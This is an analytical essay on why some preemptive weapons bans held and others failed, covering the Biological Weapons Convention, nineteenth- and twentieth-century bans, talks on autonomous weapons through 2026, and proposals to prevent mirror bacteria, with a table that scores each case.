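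In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol that would add verification to the BWC. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted about 200 pages. States would have to declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine factories and biodefence laboratories. A new organisation would visit some of these at random and could investigate a site if a party alleged a breach.

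On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, saying that no amendment could save it. He argued that the visits would not catch a cheat, who could work in a small undeclared building, and that they would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The protocol's supporters had never promised certainty, but they thought that a cheat who had to declare sites and receive visitors would need to tell many more lies, which intelligence agencies could check against what they knew. When the New York Times reported on the bomblet and the germ factory six weeks later, critics suspected that Washington had its own reasons for keeping visitors out.

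Mahley was right that a few random visits would miss a well-hidden laboratory, but the Soviet programme consisted of dozens of large sites, many disguised as ordinary industry, which the Soviet government would have had to either declare or explain. The 1991 visits suggest that even carefully stage-managed inspections can produce useful evidence. The protocol would probably have been bad at finding a small programme but fairly good at making things uncomfortable for a government running a very large one.

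The American rejection of the protocol was decisive. Several other governments also caused difficulty because they wanted to use it to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. In December 2001 the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Earlier that autumn, somebody had posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, on the site of the old Camp Detrick, who killed himself before he could stand trial.

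### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

The BWC has 189 parties, including Comoros, which joined in February 2025. In an April 2025 report, the US State Department accused two parties of breaking the treaty and raised doubts about whether two others were complying.

| State | American assessment | What the state has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme inherited from the Soviet Union, in breach of the treaty | Reports "nothing new to declare" each year and leaves out its military sites |
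| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in breach of the treaty | An empty report in 1990, then nothing |
| China | Does military research on toxins that causes concern; may not have eliminated a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s | Annual reports since 1989, none of which mentions that programme |
| Iran | Has not given up the intention to research offensive agents | Two reports since 2011, both incomplete |

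China maintains that it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. The American report gives very little evidence for its conclusions, and the US government was wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the government's 2005 report also listed Cuba and Syria among the countries that had biological weapons or were seeking them. Neither country is among the 2025 assessments. Both may have stopped, or the original evidence may have been poor, and inspectors could have helped to settle which.

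Talks on strengthening the treaty restarted after a 2022 review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a week of the group's negotiations in August 2026. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to the treaty's secretariat. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the group's mandate ends. Another review conference follows in 2027.

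The draft would create two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The second has reopened an old argument about exports. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to materials and expertise, while others insist on their right to refuse a risky sale. On verification, twenty-five years after the protocol collapsed, the draft would only set up another working group to discuss the subject. Delegates were still arguing about what that group could discuss and whether any arrangements it considered could be legally binding.

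In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but eleven months later in Geneva, American diplomats were raising questions about the words "legally binding". Software might well help to spot suspicious purchases or construction, but it would still have to infer a laboratory's purpose. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned the delegates that the whole process "risks imploding" if they fail in December.

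### A norm or an empty promise

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks people are too quick to call the BWC weak. Biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a large part of the credit. Trager makes a similar case despite the Soviet violation. He notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that a scientist could not admit to working on them. A state that cheats in secret cannot parade the weapons or openly threaten anyone with them, and it has to keep its best biologists from publishing.

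The sceptics' case is stronger than the Soviet violation alone suggests. Britain and the United States had stopped making germ weapons before the treaty. The Soviet Union carried on after joining, and by the American account China did too. It is therefore hard to find a power with a large programme that disarmed because of the treaty. Any restraint it produced must have been mostly among countries that never started programmes, where there is little to observe. Stigma may have deterred them, or they may have agreed with the American generals that the weapons were not much use. Trager accepts that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty, but suspects that leaders who like to shock their enemies would have used germs more often. That is plausible, though Iraq had germ weapons in the Gulf War and did not use them.

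It also isn't clear that inspections would have changed the outcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, but Britain accuses Russia of repeatedly using the nerve agent Novichok and of probably poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. Russia denies killing him. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, cites the frog toxin in arguing that governments should revisit the BWC, which also covers toxins. Britain took the matter to the chemical weapons inspectorate, which at least has staff and laboratories. The British statement, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, also welcomed the destruction in August of 42 munitions left over from the Assad government's chemical programme in Syria. More than a decade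 of treaty membership had not made that government honest about its weapons, but inspectors were there to help clean up when Assad fell, whereas nobody has that job for Russia's old germ laboratories.

The treaty did give other governments grounds to object. Without it, Biopreparat would have been as lawful as Pine Bluff once was, and Thatcher and Bush would have had much less to confront Gorbachev with. But those grounds became useful only after a defector had told them where to look, when the programme was already more than fifteen years old.

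The BWC seems to have worked as a norm for states that had little use for biological weapons, but to have failed with the Soviet Union, which wanted them most. The treaty survived that failure largely because the Soviet weapons did no known harm while they were secret, apart from the accident at Sverdlovsk.

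## Which other early bans held, and which failed?

People cite the four standard precedents because each can be counted as a success, but nobody can learn why bans succeed from successes alone. Even if all four bans concerned things most people found repulsive, that would not prove that revulsion makes bans hold, because the failed bans might have concerned repulsive things too. For example, people objected to dropping bombs from the air before aircraft existed, yet the great powers let their ban on it lapse.

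Armies sometimes pass up a weapon that no treaty bans, so a weapon's absence doesn't prove that a ban worked. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Negotiators never finished the treaty, but no army has adopted the weapon, although Iraq tested one in 1987 and gave it up. If the treaty had gone through, advocates of early bans would now be citing it as a success.

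Six other early bans make a fairer comparison possible.

| Ban | What it forbade | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams | Largely held for rifle bullets; armies adopted light explosive shells | An ordinary bullet already stops a soldier |
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years | Expired in 1905; leading air powers refused to renew it | Aircraft became useful |
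| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases | Collapsed in 1915 | Deadlock in the trenches, and a narrow text |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | No confirmed breach | Missiles did the job better |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Placing the same weapons on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from shore | No known breach | Submarines did the job better |
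| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Using large-scale changes to the environment as a weapon against another party | No known breach | Nobody could do it reliably |

### Bullets, balloons and gas

Peters called the laser protocol the first ban in more than a century on a specific weapon before its wide deployment. The earlier ban covered a bullet that Russia had developed to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 an improved version also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a person. The Russian government offered to give it up if other states did the same, possibly because it feared that they would all adopt it. Nineteen states signed a declaration banning it in St Petersburg in 1868.

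The signatories reasoned that the purpose of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that a weapon which makes wounds worse without putting more men out of action serves no purpose. They set the limit at 400 grams, roughly the weight of the lightest artillery shell of the day, so the ban did not affect artillery. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, secured a clause confining the ban to wars between the parties. That left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies.

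The declaration's 400-gram limit did not last. In the First World War, airmen fired explosive and incendiary bullets at airships and aeroplanes, and most armies now have light automatic cannon whose shells weigh well under 400 grams. Read literally, the declaration outlaws all of these. Lawyers now generally recognise a narrower rule, which keeps the part of the ban that restricted armies least and forbids shooting people with bullets designed to explode inside the body.

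The declaration also influenced the law on a weapon its drafters had not foreseen. In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a bullet that expanded inside the body. Critics in Parliament complained in 1898 that the bullet violated the declaration, and the government answered that it did not explode. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 the British delegate, John Ardagh, said that colonial opponents, whom he called savages, kept charging after two or three ordinary bullets had passed through them. The conference banned expanding bullets anyway. British commentators suspected, with some evidence, that the other powers mainly wanted to deprive Britain of an advantage.

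Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907 because refusing had become embarrassing, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. This is some of the better evidence that stigma can make a state give up a weapon it finds useful. But the bullets gave only a modest advantage, and Britain's most likely European enemies had already renounced them.

The delegates at The Hague banned bombing from balloons for only five years because they expected someone to invent a steerable balloon that could hit a military target. Britain refused to join. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and now opposed renewing the ban. Britain had come to support renewal because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Arthur Kuhn, a lawyer writing in 1910, thought states had accepted the original ban largely because nobody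 had yet made much progress with offensive aircraft.

In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and by the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Between the wars, governments kept trying to restrict bombing. In 1932 President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, but the World Disarmament Conference rejected the plan, partly because some delegates thought a country could use its civil aircraft as bombers.

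Britain's change of mind complicates the rule that states ban only weapons they consider useless, because a government may also support a ban when it expects a weapon to be very useful to another state. Countries that lead in the technology have the opposite interest, and in 1907 their refusal was enough to defeat the ban.

The gas declaration, by contrast, was still in force when armies broke it. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate in 1899, had refused to support it because nobody had yet developed gas shells, so nobody could show that they were inhumane. Most other powers joined. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, and German officials could argue that the declaration covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. The loophole made the decision easier to defend, but the generals used gas mainly to break the deadlock in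 the trenches.

Some scholars argue that even failed early bans are worth having, because later lawmakers can build on them. In the 1930s the League of Nations relied on a draft code on air warfare, which no government had adopted, when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese towns. Governments finally agreed on detailed rules for bombing in 1977, in an addition to the Geneva Conventions. They also renewed the ban on gas, first in 1925 and then in the far stronger Chemical Weapons Convention.

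This argument has some merit, but it sets a very low standard. Seventy-eight years passed between the balloon declaration and the rules of 1977, and in that time bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Governments might also have written the later rules anyway after seeing what bombing did. A weak early ban may be a reasonable first attempt if its failure could be repaired, as the failure over gas partly was, but otherwise the later rules would come too late.

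### Orbit, the seabed and the weather

States gave up little by accepting the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because submarines could already do nearly everything an orbiting bomb could, and the bomb would have been worse in most ways. It would have passed over its target only at certain times, nobody could have serviced it, and it might have fallen on its owner if it failed. In July 1962, the United States had also exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites, including some belonging to its allies.

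The Soviet military did want something close to the orbital nuclear weapons that the Outer Space Treaty banned. From the mid-1960s it tested a missile whose warhead would enter a low orbit and leave it before completing a full circuit, so that it could approach the United States from the south, where there were few radars. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced this in November 1967, a few weeks after the treaty took effect. He said it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit and there was no sign that the tests had used nuclear weapons. Both governments thus read the treaty as allowing the one version of the weapon that anyone wanted, and the Soviet Union kept the system in service until 1983.

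The treaty now faces a harder test. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear device to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the American claim is right, the reason is probably that American forces depend on satellites far more than they did in 1967, which would give a nuclear weapon in orbit a use that no submarine can match.

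The Seabed Treaty has had no such test. A missile fixed to the ocean floor would be harder to maintain than one in a submarine and, because it could not move, easier to find. The Soviet Union first proposed banning all military use of the seabed. The United States refused because it had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The final text allowed these devices and banned only equipment that neither superpower planned to use.

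The convention on environmental warfare followed the wartime use of cloud seeding. Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft flew about 2,600 missions over Laos and Vietnam, seeding clouds to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Nobody could establish how much extra rain they had caused. After journalists exposed the operation, senators pressed for a treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union drafted one together.

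The convention covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators took widespread to mean several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting to mean about a season, so the convention might not have outlawed everything the Americans did in Laos. It clearly forbids causing earthquakes or tidal waves and redirecting hurricanes, but no army knows how to do these things. Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, but it had signed the convention without ratifying it, and lawyers doubted that burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process.

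All three treaties have lasted, but none shows a state giving up a weapon it badly wanted, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence that early bans can stop a determined state. They may still have been worth signing, because a government that thinks of a use for a banned weapon fifty years later has to break a treaty to get it, and other governments can cite the treaty if they object.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

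Campaigners hoped to repeat the success of the laser protocol with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever activates one may not know exactly whom it will hit, or where or when. In 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss these weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and then a formal group of government experts took over.

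By the end of 2016, 19 states wanted a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The delegates had spent a good deal of time discussing what "autonomous" meant. Britain used the word for machines with nearly human abilities, which did not exist, while the campaigners used it for any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written after the 2016 talks by a supporter of a ban, criticizes both sides for seeking a definition that suited their cause.

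The CCW still works by consensus, and a review conference in December 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations because the United States, Russia and others objected. In 2023 the parties told the experts to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not settle whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement to a UN preparatory meeting.

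On 29 October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China abstained. It says it will favour a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position that a French analyst quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* calls calculated ambiguity. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the Red Cross and the campaigners wanted the work done in one year.

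The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 states wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The delegates settled on a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

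Under the compromise, the experts have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the mandate goes further than any before it but commits no state to a treaty. The General Assembly's vote does not change this, because its resolutions cannot oblige states to negotiate.

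Blinding lasers were still prototypes when they were banned, 22 years after Sweden's first proposal. The talks on autonomous weapons are only in their fourteenth year, so slowness alone does not explain the difference. Autonomous weapons are "already a reality", according to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports only activists' claims that armies have used such drones in a few places but not widely. Even by that account, it is too late for a fully preemptive ban.

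The most important difference is that the leading armies want autonomous weapons. An autonomous system can replace a soldier who might die, and a drone that finds its own target can continue its attack even after the enemy jams its radio link. The United States could give up blinding lasers because it saw little military need for them, but the three major arms producers that resisted binding rules in 2026 all expect to use autonomous weapons.

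Autonomy is also much harder to define than a blinding laser, which is designed to do one thing. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It gives the example of a walking robot that carries explosives to a fixed location and blows up, although the army post there has meanwhile become a makeshift hospital. A definition strict enough to forbid this robot would come close to forbidding cruise missiles, which operators can rarely redirect after launch. Many countries would also want an exemption for the defensive systems they rely on to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

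Breaches would also be difficult to prove. If an army started blinding soldiers with lasers, doctors could recognise the injuries. But a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of code or a switch, which its owner could change after an inspection. Somebody examining the wreckage usually could not tell whether a person had approved the strike.

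Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did after their own talks there broke down in the 1990s. Those supporters wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which more than 160 states joined. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) objected that a ban on killer robots would be of little use if only countries that don't make them joined. The landmine treaty supports this objection only in part. It made the weapon disreputable even in some countries that stayed out, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

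### Mirror bacteria

The newest attempt is strictly preemptive, because its target, the mirror bacterium, does not exist. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them.

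In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, a cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report to support the case. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would probably not work on it either, and the viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect or digest it. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it.

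One objection to the claim of danger is that a mirror bacterium would find less to eat, because many nutrients have a handedness and it could not use most of the natural ones. The scientists replied that some common nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers might give the organism the ability to digest others. A UK government note points out that the same mismatch might stop a mirror bacterium from invading its host's cells, and that nobody knows how this would balance against its ability to evade the immune system. The case for the danger rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on general biology, since the only direct test would be to build the organism.

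Several of the scientists who wrote the warning had seen a mirror organism as a long-term goal and changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. This makes their warning more credible. They argued that no containment is perfect, so nobody should make mirror bacteria and funders should not pay for such research. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had proposed doing recombinant DNA work in very secure laboratories.

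The scientists estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would take a large investment to create. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post summarising their article, put them decades away at the current rate, since few laboratories work on them and those have little money. This helps a ban, because very few people would have to give anything up. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared the problem with that of nuclear weapons and judged it easier, because experts raised the alarm before the technology existed and mirror bacteria appear to have few benefits to set against the risk.

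By 2026 the warning had reached governments and international bodies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* said that international guardrails should come well before anyone can create a mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), urged Washington to work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because both take years, and treated medicines and other countermeasures only as a limited fallback. Both documents are recommendations, and no treaty forbids a scientist to make a mirror bacterium out of curiosity, though the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would already forbid making one as a weapon.

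Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the agreement among scientists would suggest. It is hard to decide where research should stop, because mirror molecules have real uses but are also the parts of a mirror cell. The body breaks them down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror DNA might store data more durably than natural DNA. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) names complete mirror genomes and sets of proteins as possible key precursors, and says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria.

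A ban on the finished mirror organism alone would leave a laboratory free to take every step but the last. Extending the ban to mirror molecules would stop useful chemistry, and companies that hope to sell drugs made from them would probably resist it. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Straits Times article favours screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA while still allowing useful mirror molecules. Screening could act as a checkpoint that neither the cloners nor He Jiankui had to pass, but only if nearly all the companies that make DNA to order take part.

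It is too early to count the scientists' appeal as a success, and it will be for years. Nobody could make a mirror bacterium today, so the absence of one is no evidence that the appeal is working. Better evidence would be a laboratory that had the money and skill to build a mirror genome and chose not to, or a funder that refused to pay for one. Some of the scientists who made the appeal have abandoned the goal themselves, which is a start, but they were already convinced by the argument.

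## What separates the bans that held from those that failed?

It is too early to know whether scientists will refrain from making mirror bacteria, but several scholars have tried to explain why some older bans held and others failed. They differ on details but agree that governments rarely give up a weapon they find useful.

### The scholars' explanations

Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army reservist, gives the most detailed account in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. He puts effectiveness first. However horrible the injuries, states have resisted strict limits on weapons that reach enemies nothing else can reach, as flamethrowers do with soldiers in bunkers, and on weapons that win wars outright, as nuclear weapons might. He finds that a weapon is easier to restrict if armies have not yet deployed it, if field hospitals cannot treat the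 wounds, or if the public loathes it. It is harder to restrict if it threatens the existing balance of power, as the crossbow threatened mounted nobles.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight traits of successful bans. She notes that most failed bans tried to prohibit extremely effective weapons when no other weapon could do the same job.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) considers whether states want a ban and whether they could keep one. States want a ban when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can keep it when the rule is simple, armies can obey it in practice, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few countries have to agree. An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) gives much the same conditions more briefly.

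The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it seems. Scharre and Lamberth build on Watts and Crootof, and Brundage's appendix cites Watts, Crootof and Scharre, who also contributed to it. All of them drew their lessons from many of the same weapons.

They also read some of the evidence in opposite ways. Watts thinks states gave up chemical weapons partly because gas never offered much military advantage. Crootof says gas has proved useful many times and treats the ban as an exception to the rule. Scharre and Lamberth agree with her, noting that the mere threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

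### Seven conditions

Most of these ideas fit into seven conditions, which can be stated precisely enough to check:

- Clear line: a person who saw the object or the act could tell whether the ban covered it, without knowing what its owner intended.
- Low value: the people able to make the technology had little use for it, or had something else that did nearly the same job.
- Few makers: no more than about ten countries or laboratories could have made it.
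- Stigma: people who stood to gain from the technology condemned it too, or hid their interest in it.
- Detectable violations: outsiders would probably learn of a breach within about a year, without a defector or a confession.
- Tolerance of a breach: a single violation would not do irreparable harm or push others into copying it.
- Early timing: nobody was yet making the technology in quantity or using it routinely.

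None of the scholars lists tolerance of a breach separately, although Brundage and colleagues mention that agreements are harder to hold together when one defection gives others a reason to defect. This section omits some of the scholars' items. Crootof's last trait is that enough states commit to the ban, which is close to saying that bans succeed when states want them to. She and Scharre also think an earlier ban on a similar weapon helps, as the ancient rules against poison helped the ban on gas. But almost every weapon resembles some earlier one, so a scholar who knows that a ban succeeded can usually find an earlier ban that resembles it.

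### Scoring the cases

In the table, "at first" means that a condition held when the ban began and later lapsed. The bottom two rows cover technologies that no treaty bans yet.

| Ban | Clear line | Low value | Few makers | Stigma | Detectable | Tolerates a breach | Early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Yes | At first | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held for rifles, lapsed for light shells |
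| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Largely held in war |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Yes | At first | At first | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Lapsed |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Partly | At first | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Held |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held |
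| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Massive Soviet breach |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Held until the review |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Partly | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Cloned children, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No confirmed breach |
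| Gene-edited children, 1997 | Yes | Partly | At first | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | One known breach |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No ban agreed |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No ban yet |

Many of these scores are open to dispute.

Crootof and Scharre both call the laser ban clear, but it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so an inspector would have to know what the designer intended. Crootof counts the balloon declaration among the vague bans because it extended to "other new methods of a similar nature", but the bigger problem was that it clearly covered aeroplanes. The orbital ban counts as clear because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that it did not cover the Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit.

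The scores for low value are based on what people thought at the time. Lasers get a "yes" although the US Marine Corps still had a requirement for one, and orbital weapons get a "yes" although the Soviet military wanted something close to them. Biological weapons get a "partly" because the superpowers disagreed about their worth. Gene editing also gets a "partly" because embryo testing already serves most, but not all, of the parents who might want it. The pause on recombinant DNA is the only adopted ban with a "no", because the biologists were eager to do the experiments.

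Some technologies also spread after the ban. About seven countries were developing laser weapons in 1995, but the lead that Red Cross experts estimated they had should have run out by now. Nobody could edit an embryo precisely in 1997, but an associate professor could by 2018. Gas is rated "yes" because only a handful of countries had the chemical industry to make it on the scale of the First World War. Biological weapons are rated "no" because a country that can make vaccines has much of the necessary equipment. Recombinant DNA is rated "partly" because the method was spreading between laboratories during the pause.

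The nuclear powers paraded their missiles in public, so shame clearly did not keep these weapons out of orbit or off the seabed. The Soviet Union disguised its germ factories as a drug business, which is good evidence of stigma, though it did not stop the work. Blinding lasers also carried a stigma. Norinco advertised one in a sales leaflet but seems to have withdrawn it within about a year. Gene editing is only partly stigmatized, since companies now openly raise money for it. People already abhorred poison when states banned gas shells, but they had not yet seen what gas would do.

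Doctors could recognise the wounds from most of the banned battlefield weapons, and according to *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the use of blinding lasers would be straightforward to prove. Orbital weapons are only partly detectable because other countries can track a satellite but may not know what is inside it. Environmental warfare is hard to detect. American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos for years before journalists found out.

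Judging whether a ban could tolerate a breach involves the most guesswork. The norm against heritable gene editing was tested directly by the birth of three edited children, and it survived. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) survived a far larger breach by the Soviet Union, but a release of Soviet smallpox might have been impossible to contain. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage other countries' satellites, though a rival with nuclear-armed submarines would have little reason to copy it. In the 1970s nobody could rule out that recombinant bacteria would cause an epidemic, but within a few years the danger looked minimal. The bans on balloons and gas are rated as unable to tolerate a breach partly with hindsight, because armies did copy one another.

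Expanding bullets are rated "no" on timing because a factory was already making them when they were banned, whereas armies had not yet widely adopted explosive bullets when those were banned. Environmental warfare is rated "partly" because the treaty came after cloud seeding but before anyone could redirect a hurricane.

Crootof found in 2015 that only one of her eight traits, an active public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Mirror bacteria partly meet the clarity criterion, because the finished organism is easy to define but the point at which research towards it should stop is not.

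### Which conditions tell the cases apart

The low value of the banned technology best separates the bans that held from those that failed. Nobody has confirmed a breach of any of the five bans on technologies whose value stayed low. Three other bans covered weapons that had little value at first, and all three gave way, in whole or part, once the weapons became useful. Results were mixed where people disagreed about the technology's value. Armies largely kept to the rule on expanding bullets, one scientist broke the rule on edited babies, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an industrial scale.

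The recombinant DNA pause is the only ban that held even though the scientists it restrained badly wanted to do the experiments it forbade. This suggests that a short halt with a fixed review can survive strong temptation, but it isn't evidence that a permanent ban can.

Scharre and Lamberth's longer list, which goes back to ancient India, contains another exception. From 1607, Japan's shoguns effectively prohibited the production of firearms for about 250 years, even though firearms were useful. The shoguns ruled the whole country and wanted to keep guns from their own subjects, which is a very different position from that of governments negotiating with armed rivals.

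The two adopted bans that collapsed were also the only two that could not tolerate a breach. For weapons, tolerating a breach is nearly the same condition as low value, because an army copies a rival's breach only if the weapon works. The two conditions differ for mirror bacteria, which would be of little use to anyone but might do permanent harm if a single laboratory made them.

A ban can also be easier to keep if one side's breach would lead others to breach it too. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies in wartime hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that it hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding. By their account, this fear at first kept Hitler from bombing British cities, and Germany never used gas in the Second World War against powers that could retaliate with it. If the fear fails to deter an army, as it did near Ypres in 1915, the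 ban may collapse altogether.

How easily violations can be detected does not separate the bans that held from those that failed. Both bans that collapsed outright concerned weapons that everybody could see in use, while most of the bans whose violations are hard to detect seem to have held. However, an undiscovered breach would look like compliance, as the Soviet programme did for years. Verification requirements are also rare outside nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that have them, but only two other major arms agreements since 1945, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. The table contains no ban with inspections, so it gives no evidence of what inspections would add.

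Some bans with clear lines held, and others failed. The 400-gram limit of 1868 is the most exact rule in the table, but armies ignored it as soon as light explosive shells became useful. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans do better when they address a weapon's intended effect, since nobody can predict the technical details. But checking a weapon's intended effect is harder than checking its weight.

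Scharre and Lamberth also find that outright bans last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as the restrictions on submarines before the Second World War, which broke down in combat. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in the Yale Law Journal, disagrees, arguing from the 1996 landmine rules that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. The history of landmines partly supports both views. Scharre and Lamberth rate the original 1980 rules as unsuccessful and the 1997 ban as generally successful, but those three countries never joined the ban.

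The ban on gas failed even though gas had few makers, and the ban on expanding bullets survived even though almost any army could make them. Evidence that the number of makers matters comes from treaties that were not early bans. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their agreements on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles during the Cold War. Scharre and Lamberth link the later collapse of both agreements to the rise of other powers.

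The evidence on stigma is mixed too. Three restraints held without it, and the largest breach in the table involved the most heavily stigmatised weapons. But Britain's decision to give up expanding bullets is hard to explain without stigma.

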